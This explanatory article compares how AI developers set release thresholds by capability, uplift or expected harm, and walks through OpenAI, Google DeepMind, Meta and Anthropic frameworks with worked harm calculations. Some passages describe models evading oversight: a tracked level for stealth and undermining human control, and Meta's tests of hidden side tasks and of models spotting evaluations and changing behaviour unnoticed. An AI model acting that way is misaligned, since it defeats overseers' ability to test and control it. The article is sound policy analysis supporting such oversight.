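# Capability, Uplift or Expected Harm: How AI Developers Decide Whether to Release a Model

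## Release decisions and the terms used to judge them

A release decision is a developer's choice whether to let other people use an AI model it has trained, and in what form. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because the abilities that make them useful to a chemist or a programmer can also help someone make a poison or break into a network. A developer can judge the danger by capability, uplift or expected harm. Capability is what the model can do. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. Expected harm is how much damage the release is likely to cause.

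A developer that releases a model accepts some risk, even if it never puts a number on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that deploys a system and so accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon using the system's instructions. The capability, uplift and expected harm tests are three ways of deciding when such a risk is too large.

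### Four release conditions

A developer can choose how much access to give to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguished six levels, from fully closed to fully open. For judging risk, four release conditions cover most cases. With internal use, only the developer's staff run the model. With vetted-partner access, the developer also admits chosen outsiders after checking who they are. With a public service, anyone can use the model through an app or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests to the model), but the model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents. With downloadable weights, anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy, because the weights are the numbers a model learns in training and they determine its output.

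Under the first three conditions, the developer can still watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model after release. It loses nearly all of this control when the weights are downloadable. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that hosting sites can stop further downloads, but users keep their existing copies and can share them. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and by default the developer sees none of this. Because nobody can recall published weights, the decision to publish them has to remain justified whatever people later learn to do with the model.

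The same loss of control has benefits. Researchers can study a downloadable model in detail, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to another company, and developers can adapt it to languages that large firms neglect. Internal use also carries some risk, because thieves might steal the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but their *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

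### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most leading developers now publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. In these frameworks, companies usually promise that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, they will apply certain safeguards before going further. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

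Much of this goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to voluntary commitments. According to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it chose them. A company should continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, would stay below its thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

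The commitments leave open what a threshold should measure. A closing note allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, so a signatory could in good faith adopt any of the three tests. Governments at the summit also left the measure open. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared "risk thresholds", partly by agreeing when model *capabilities* could pose severe risks without safeguards.

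A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards, or bars release until the developer has put them in place. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability or expected amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues offer a template for a risk threshold, under which a release may add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of economic damage with the system. Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues observe that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

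### The chain from ability to harm

Misuse of a model causes damage only if several conditions are met. The model must be able to do a task that an attack requires, and a person must do better at that task with the model than without it. Someone must then attempt an attack, and the attack must succeed and cause damage. The capability test examines the first condition and the uplift test examines the second. Estimating expected harm requires knowing something about all of them.

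Risk modellers assign numbers to the later links and multiply them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each try a certain attack five times a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and an expected harm of $10 million a year. This is the baseline, the situation without the model, against which assessors measure uplift or added risk. If a model doubles the chance of success, expected harm rises to $20 million. If it also draws in another 200 groups that would never have tried without it, expected harm rises to $40 million, $30 million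 of which is due to the model.

An attack with several stages works only if every stage works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. The one-in-twenty chance above might come from three stages with probabilities of one half, two fifths and one quarter. A model that raises the last stage from a quarter to a half doubles the total. But if attackers already pass a stage nine times in ten, even a model that makes success there certain raises the total by at most about a ninth. A modest ability that helps with the stage where most attackers fail can therefore add much more harm than an impressive ability that helps with a stage they usually pass.

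Expected harm also depends on how a model is released. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the harm from a model by an exposure factor, which is set at 1 for a public service. Restricted access brings the factor below 1, and downloadable weights can push it above 1. With the paper's central figures for cyberattacks, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. Those figures are the researchers' own illustrative guesses, so the 1.5% is unreliable. There is a stronger case for the paper's general conclusion that a model can be too dangerous to offer to the public and still be acceptable for internal use.

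### One model under three tests

Some AI systems are good at finding flaws in software. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a pipeline of AI agents that has found 203 confirmed "zero-day" flaws (flaws unknown to the people responsible for the software) in open-source programs.

Under the capability test, developers judge whether the model can find flaws of a given difficulty, and perhaps whether it can turn them into working attacks. Testers can measure this without any attacker or victim, by giving the model programs with known flaws and counting how many it finds, or by placing it in a simulated company network and seeing how far it gets. They need to specify which ability they mean, since finding a flaw, exploiting it and carrying out a complete intrusion are separate skills that can improve at different speeds. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw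 out the model's best performance, so a low score may reflect a weak model or too little effort in testing. On one simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues discuss, letting models process 100 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

In cybersecurity, uplift is how many more software flaws someone finds with a model than with existing tools, or how much sooner they find them. Attackers had such tools long before language models. Kapoor and colleagues mention fuzzers, which bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing defences. The natural way to measure uplift is an uplift study, in which researchers give the same task to people with and without the model and compare the results. A model that saves a professional an afternoon may enormously help a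 novice who could find nothing before, so a study of one is weak evidence about the other. If the model can run a whole attack by itself, its capability and the uplift it provides are nearly the same, because a novice only has to start the attack.

Estimating expected harm requires much more information: how many people would use the model to attack someone, how often and against whom, what the victims would lose, and how much of it they would have lost anyway. Testing the model alone cannot provide this information. Murray and colleagues built their baselines from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, and for one attack scenario they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate what AI would change.

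An estimate of harm must also account for defenders, who can use the same model to find and repair flaws. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them, but defenders usually have better access to their own systems. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that downloadable models added little risk in this area. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with such models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. TitanCA's results show how far the ability to automate this search has advanced since then, but they don't test the assumption about defenders, which heavily affects any estimate of harm.

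The release condition also matters in this example. A developer that runs a public service can monitor requests, but it may not be able to tell a security engineer from a burglar when both ask the model to look for flaws in the same program. Kapoor and colleagues point to this difficulty when they warn against assuming that closed models are intrinsically safer.

Finally, suppose that a rival's downloadable model already finds nearly the same flaws. The new release may then have a small marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the risk that already exists, including the risk from other developers' models. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists heightened marginal risk among the features that make a danger suitable for a safety framework. But Bengio and colleagues caution that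 many small additions can add up to a large one. It is also disputed whether the baseline should include other companies' models at all.

### Where the tests overlap

The three tests differ in how much of the chain from a model's capabilities to harm they cover. Uplift falls between capability and expected harm, and companies often write it into rules that they call capability thresholds. A typical rule applies if a model can meaningfully assist novices in creating and deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Deciding whether the rule applies requires knowing what novices can do without the model, so it is a test of uplift.

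Koessler and colleagues describe how a company could derive a capability limit from a risk limit. The company would first decide how much risk is too much, then map the ways a model might lead to harm, and use that map to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The final rule would be stated only in terms of capability, but it would be based on a judgment about harm. They recommend roughly this approach for now, because risk is closer to what society cares about while capability is much easier to measure.

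The outcome criterion is an intermediate type. It starts from a specified harm and the threat scenarios that could lead to it. Each threat scenario describes how a given actor could use the model to cause that harm. The assessor then checks whether release would cause the harm or make it materially more likely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats this approach as a conceptual link between capability and risk thresholds. An outcome criterion need not contain a number. For example, a developer can ask whether its model would make a particular attack possible without estimating the expected loss in dollars or lives.

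These terms are not used consistently. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues classify as capability thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on a meeting of specialists, warns that no universally accepted definitions exist. Several participants at that meeting also found it hard to translate one kind of threshold into another. The kind of threshold a developer uses can change the outcome for a model. Anterola and colleagues compare OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks, which depends on what the model can do, with Google DeepMind's, which depends on uplift and additional expected harm. They conclude that the same model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

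## What the companies' written rules ask

The difference between OpenAI's cyber level and Google DeepMind's, like most other differences between frameworks, depends on a few phrases in each company's framework. The phrases that matter state the condition that puts a model into a restricted class, the situation used for comparison, and what the company must then do.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

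OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) in September 2026. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research.

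OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the model to the harm. It must be measurable, with tests whose results closely follow the potential for harm. It must be severe. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome at the same scale or cost with existing tools (OpenAI suggests those of 2021 as the reference) and no frontier AI. Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

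The requirement that dangers be measurable can lead to lighter treatment of a danger that is hard to test, however large it is. OpenAI puts dangers that don't meet its criteria but still concern it into "Research Categories", which it promises to study further. It moved nuclear weapons there in 2025, explaining that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion from the framework.

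OpenAI sets two levels for the areas it tracks. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The detailed definitions mix capability with uplift. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021. This is a test of uplift for a specific group against a baseline. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI doesn't specify the attackers or the tools they would otherwise use, so testers can largely judge whether a model meets this definition by watching what it does.

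The Critical cyber level is more plainly about ability. A model reaches it if it can find zero-day flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a goal.

To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning scores. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can then order deeper work, such as laboratory studies or having specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the company treats their result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. The committee judges the evidence as a whole, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

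OpenAI can still release a model rated High, but it must first judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm in the proposed deployment, taking account of what other companies have already released. Capability therefore determines whether a model needs this review, but the release decision depends on OpenAI's judgment of the remaining risk, for which it gives no number.

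The written rule is stricter for Critical models, which need safeguards during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

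The case arose in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model called Astra, and that it was pausing activities with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising to revise the framework. By then it had also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, and was holding back its largest planned run while continuing smaller-scale work.

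On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model broadly two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). In this first case, the Critical level led to delays and stronger safeguards but never completely stopped Astra's development.

In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework covers much smaller harms, starting at a single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. Yet its upper two tiers for biological weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. If OpenAI uses the same thresholds for 50 deaths and for thousands,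 it cannot have derived them with any precision from the amount of harm it wants to prevent.

### Google DeepMind's use of expected harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) is built around "Critical Capability Levels". The company traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, but Google DeepMind's final rule still refers to harm. A model reaches the cyber level when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In a footnote, the company defines "additional" as compared with a world without generative AI. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has the same form but specifies actors with low to medium resources.

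Taken literally, the cyber definition means that a model could automate difficult intrusions and still fall short of the level if few criminals used it or if defenders blocked most of the attacks. However, Google DeepMind does not quantify "severe" or give a method for calculating expected harm.

It does describe "early warning evaluations", which test for the dangerous capabilities in its threat scenarios. It sets alert thresholds somewhat below each critical level, so that a model is unlikely to cross the level unnoticed between two assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts analyse how close it is to the critical level and what risk it poses. An outsider who saw the test scores could check whether the alert was justified, but it would be much harder to check whether the model had met the definition of the critical level, because that depends on the experts' view of attackers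 and victims.

Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind will release it outside the company only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to offer the model, how often people have attempted such misuse before, and what comparable models are already public. The company also requires a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough. These requirements don't apply to internal use or further development, where Google DeepMind considers its ordinary controls on staff sufficient. The company can also accept weaker protection of the model's weights than it recommends if it judges that publishing them would do more good than harm.

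Version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" for less extreme dangers. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a company post updated when the levels appeared, presents them as a way to spot such dangers sooner. The tracked level for weapons covers the same low to medium resourced actors but requires only a material risk of attacks that do significant, though not severe, harm. Models that reach it get a residual risk assessment but not a full safety case. Cybersecurity has no tracked level so far.

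The other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out relevant facts about its own deployment. A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Uncertainty is therefore enough to trigger the review, whereas the cyber level requires someone to make the case that the model adds severe expected harm.

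### How Meta works back from an outcome

Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led". In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta (2025) argued that a capability on its own is a poor guide to danger, since the same capability can serve good and bad ends. It added that the disasters worth preventing change less from one model to the next than capabilities do. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), keeps and extends this method.

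Meta starts by choosing catastrophic outcomes. One is a cyberattack that AI has made much easier or cheaper to carry out, and that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Staff and outside experts then write threat scenarios that could lead to these outcomes. In the cyberattack scenario, an AI system contributes substantially to a break-in at an organisation with security typical of its kind. The attackers might hold the organisation to ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property, far more cheaply or quickly than they could without frontier AI. Next, Meta lists the enabling capabilities the scenario depends on, such as running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms, or mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could.

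Meta first tries to rule out the danger with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it as moderate risk or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, it gets a provisional high rating and goes on to harder tests, including a simulated corporate network with several machines and standard defences. Meta's example of a result that confirms the high rating is a single complete intrusion that triggers no alarm.

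How Meta prepares a model for testing depends on the planned release. For internal use, it tests the base model. For a public service, it adds tools and supporting software, and if outsiders will be able to retrain the model, Meta retrains it too. The same model can therefore get different ratings depending on how it will be released. Meta does all of this before applying safeguards. After applying them, it assesses the residual risk, usually by asking again how much the protected model would contribute to a threat scenario. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk then decides on deployment.

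So Meta starts from a harm and ends with a hacking test that OpenAI could use unchanged. The early steps are still useful because they determine which tests the company runs and why a given score should matter. But Meta does not estimate how many groups would attempt the break-in or what their victims would lose. Its method is therefore an outcome criterion that relies on capability tests, and is far from an estimate of expected harm. Some of its outcomes also leave out the resulting damage, such as those for biology, which concern the development or spread of weapons and state no number of casualties.

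### Meta's four criteria and the change of baseline

Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its own list, which adds measurability. Meta's definition of "plausible" has much the same effect, because it must be possible to define a threat scenario that testers can simulate. Meta leaves harms that build up gradually, or that people can partly repair, to its other safety processes.

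The two versions define "net new" differently. In version 1.1, Meta asked whether anyone could already bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources. By 2025 those tools included other companies' AI models, so an outcome a rival's model already made possible might no longer count as new. In version 2, Meta asks what people could do without access to general-purpose AI, so a danger stays in scope even after several companies' models have created it.

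The change did not extend to uplift studies, which both versions define as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Under version 2, then, Meta chooses its outcomes by comparison with a world without general-purpose AI, but its uplift studies compare a new model with what people can do using existing ones. A model only slightly better than its predecessors could show almost no uplift in such a study while contributing heavily to an outcome the framework covers.

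### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Both versions have three risk levels. In version 1.1, Meta rated a model critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model, and if the company could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would stop developing a critical model. A model was high risk if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling anyone to complete it, and Meta would not release it. A moderate-risk model gave no significant uplift, and Meta could release it.

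The word "uniquely" makes the critical level very narrow. Suppose two companies each have a model that could take a small group through the same attack. Neither model is critical, because the group could use the other one instead, so the rule stops applying once a second model poses the same danger. Strictly speaking, neither model is high risk either, because that level was for models that do *not* enable a scenario. Meta's reviewers would presumably have found a sensible way around this, but the text did not include one.

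The upper two levels of version 1.1, high and critical, also seem to differ little in practice. At either level, Meta would hold the model back, limit access to a few staff and look for safeguards that brought the risk down to moderate. It would pause development only for a critical model, and the pause might not last, because Meta would first look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a further scenario and rate the model again, perhaps as high rather than critical.

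Version 2 fixes much of this. The main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Partial help counts, and so does help that another model could also give. The upper two levels now differ mainly in when the danger arises. A model is high risk if *deploying* it could contribute substantially to a scenario. It is critical if *continuing to develop* it could do so, for instance because someone might steal the weights or the model might act on its own. Meta keeps "uniquely enable" as a second route to the critical level, for deployment risks it cannot mitigate, but has removed the sentence about the scenario not occurring without this particular model.

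The new rule applies to more models but requires less of Meta when it applies. "Stop development" became "Develop with mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it looks for high-risk models, since staff already had to reduce the risk to moderate under version 1.1. It matters more for critical models, which Meta may now continue developing if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", although elsewhere in the same document it promises to continue only once validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

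Meta gives one example of what it accepts as a sufficient safeguard for biology, based on a set of test questions called BioTIER. A model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. A model could therefore meet the second threshold and still give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions when those methods are used. Meta treats these figures as minimums to be considered with other evidence and may raise them for more capable models, but they are the most specific acceptance standard it gives for biology.

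### Loss of control as a failure of safeguards

Version 2 also covers loss of control, in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain it. Here Meta starts from two failures of control mechanisms rather than from a catastrophe. The failures are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation, and either can happen without anyone being harmed. Meta reasons that many different paths to disaster involve the same few failures, and that the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee. It assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow once a system stopped behaving as intended.

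That assumption replaces the threat scenarios used elsewhere in the framework, so the tests measure abilities. One early checkpoint is whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Another is whether it can pursue a hidden side task while doing its main one well. A model that passes either faces harder tests, including one of whether it can recognise that it is being evaluated and adapt its behaviour without being caught.

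Meta supplements these with tests of what a model tends to do, because a model that can deceive a monitor may not be likely to try. For example, Meta suggests a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty. Even so, the outcome-led method now closely resembles a list of capability thresholds. This is a reasonable response to a danger with no past cases to learn from, but it weakens Meta's claim that outcomes are a firmer starting point than capabilities.

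### Anthropic's move away from fixed safeguards

Anthropic has moved from strict capability thresholds to something closer to a general weighing of risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied each threshold to a set of safeguards. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), if a model reached certain capabilities, the company had to upgrade to its "ASL-3" standards, one for protecting the weights from theft and one for preventing misuse of a deployed model. The planned deployment safeguards included access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, later review of conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the filters.

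Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, was the last of this kind. Its thresholds included substantial uplift to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the ability to dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems. The safeguards were less fixed than the design suggests, since version 2.2's only change was to a footnote, so that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders.

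Rules like these make failures easy to see. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. But the rules work only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 the company admitted that ruling this out for one of its AI research thresholds took more subjective judgment than it liked.

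Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the company's deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work. The policy still matches capability thresholds with safeguards, but as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic makes its own decisions through the Risk Reports, where it weighs its models' risks against their benefits.

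A Risk Report can consider factors that a threshold leaves out, such as how well the safeguards work and the combined risk from several models. But the company loses a simple test of whether it has kept its word. Under version 2.2, an outsider who knew that a model had crossed a threshold could ask whether the required safeguards were in place, whereas version 3 leaves them to dispute a judgment about risks and benefits, using evidence that mostly belongs to Anthropic.

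Anthropic has since added some outside scrutiny. Version 3.2 of its policy allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

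The thresholds have kept changing. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for the production of *novel* chemical or biological weapons, which is close to OpenAI's Critical level for biology. Anthropic revised the definition in version 3.3, in May 2026, to better fit the threat it had in mind.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

All four companies have a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and none defines it by a harm. The companies worry that abilities and dangers could appear faster than anyone can test for them. Because they can't count victims or measure how much the model helps an attacker, they mostly compare the pace of progress with the past.

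OpenAI rates a model High if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level requires full automation of research. One sign would be an agent better than any human researcher, and another would be progress equal to one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator, since it appears only after the acceleration has begun.

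Google DeepMind has a similar difficulty with its acceleration level. A model reaches that level once people have used it to push AI progress well above historical rates, which no test before use can show. The higher level, for automation, depends on the model's ability to do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that two years of advances at the pace of 2018 to 2024 would fit into one. In version 3.1 of its rules, the company clarified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Doubling the researchers' productivity may not double progress, because they may still have to wait for the same computers.

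Meta looks at benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It suggests that progress has accelerated substantially if, in several fields, a model reaches the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication, and if this happens with at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Outsiders can check this more easily than the other companies' measures, but a run of easy benchmarks would look like an acceleration.

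### The rules side by side

The table leaves out the thresholds for automated research. "Safeguards count" refers to whether a company considers its own protections when deciding whether a model has reached the level, or only afterwards, when deciding what to do with the model.

| Rule | Trigger | Baseline named | Safeguards count | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Tools of 2021 for biology; none for cyber | Afterwards | Release only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
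| OpenAI, Critical | Opens a new kind of route to severe harm | None in the biology and cyber definitions | Afterwards | Safeguards during development; halt until OpenAI has specified their standard |
| Google DeepMind, critical levels for cyber and weapons | Uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI | Afterwards | External release only if residual risk is acceptable, supported by a safety case |
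| Google DeepMind, tracked level for weapons | Uplift that creates a material risk of significant harm | A world without generative AI | Afterwards | External release only if residual risk is acceptable |
| Meta, version 1.1, high | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Existing tools, including AI | Afterwards | No release until risk is moderate |
| Meta, version 1.1, critical | Uniquely enables a threat scenario | Existing tools, including AI | From the start: only risks that Meta cannot mitigate qualify | Stop development |
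| Meta, version 2, high | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Existing tools without general-purpose AI, though uplift studies include it | Afterwards | Deploy once safeguards bring risk to moderate or lower |
| Meta, version 2, critical | Development could substantially contribute, or deployment could uniquely enable | As for high | From the start for "uniquely enable"; otherwise afterwards | Develop only with safeguards and acceptable risk |
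| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Model reaches a listed capability | Varies by threshold | Afterwards | Upgrade to the matching safeguard standard |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Risk Reports cover all deployed models; thresholds are advice to the industry | Varies by threshold | Within the Risk Report | Anthropic weighs risks against benefits and may pause |

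## The case for limits on expected harm, and the choice of baseline

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have written down what they will do when a model reaches a certain level, but they say little about why they chose that level. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk, which would give companies a justification for where they set them. They consider risk thresholds more principled but capability thresholds easier to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. Risk estimates could play a more direct part in the decision if they become more reliable.

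### Why start from harm

Suppose a company refuses to release any model that can break into a certain simulated network. To explain why that network matters, its staff would have to talk about real attacks and their victims. A limit on expected harm makes this reasoning explicit. It also lets the company compare different kinds of danger. Nobody can tell just by looking at them whether a threshold for laboratory skills is stricter than one for hacking skills. If the company derived both from a limit on expected deaths or losses, it could check that it wasn't devoting most of its effort to the smaller danger.

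Setting a limit on expected harm means deciding how much harm is acceptable in return for a model's benefits, and most of the people who would bear the harm have no say in the company. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to make this decision. Companies have mostly avoided making it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every developer scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

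Capability is easier to evaluate than expected harm, but it is still hard to evaluate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model definitely needed them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how hard it is for a company to assess even its own model. Testing has also become harder because the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. These problems also affect estimates of harm, because any such estimate needs the model's capability as an input. Errors in the capability tests therefore carry over into the estimate, and estimating the harm introduces more.

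Koessler and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long used numerical limits. In the United States, the guideline for a catastrophic aircraft failure is about one in a billion per flight hour. For reactors, a common benchmark is one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. Such failures are too rare to measure directly, so engineers calculate their probability from the failure rates of parts they have tested many times. They also add backups so that one broken part is unlikely to make the whole system fail.

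AI developers have no record of failures comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. Attackers also adapt to exploit weak points, unlike a crack in a wing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, adds that models become complex in new ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to argue for their safety as rigorously as in those industries. The comparison is a good reason to choose a limit in advance and make the developer argue that its model stays within it, but it doesn't justify expecting AI risk estimates to be nearly as precise.

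### Calculating the added harm

The harm that a release adds can be written as a difference between two products:

added harm = E × (N₁ × p₁ × H₁ − N₀ × p₀ × H₀)

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. The subscript 1 stands for a world where everyone can use the model, and 0 for a world without it. E is the exposure factor from Anterola and colleagues' model, which equals 1 for a public service.

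Suppose criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 1,000 times a year, and each success costs the victim $5 million. Without the model, 20 attempts (2%) succeed, causing $100 million of harm. With the model, 40 (4%) succeed, causing $200 million. Releasing the model to the public therefore adds $100 million of harm a year.

Now suppose that criminals attempt the attack only ten times a year. The model still doubles their chance of success, so an uplift study would give the same result, but the added harm is only $1 million. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want limits on added risk to be set in absolute amounts. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

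Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 attempts, the developer admits only vetted partners and this cuts exposure to 5% of the public level. The added harm falls to $5 million. If the company's limit is $10 million a year, the model fails the test for public release but passes it for vetted access. A capability threshold that ignored access would treat both releases the same. *CENTRY* (2026) makes the general point that risk doesn't depend on the model alone.

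The exposure factor is based on the assumption that the 5% who get through vetting are typical criminals, in which case $5 million is right. But vetting may mostly stop amateurs, while a well-funded group could set up a convincing front company and attack richer victims. If each successful attack by such a group causes $20 million in harm, vetted access adds $20 million a year and also fails the test.

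Expected harm also treats a steady loss and a rare disaster alike. A release that reliably adds $10 million of damage every year has the same expected harm as one that adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. A society might reasonably accept the steady loss but refuse the risk of disaster, since victims can insure against small thefts more easily than a country can recover from a ruined power grid. A company can therefore set separate limits for harms of different sizes. Koessler and colleagues' template allows this by limiting the increase in the chance of a stated amount of damage.

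### Working back to a capability threshold

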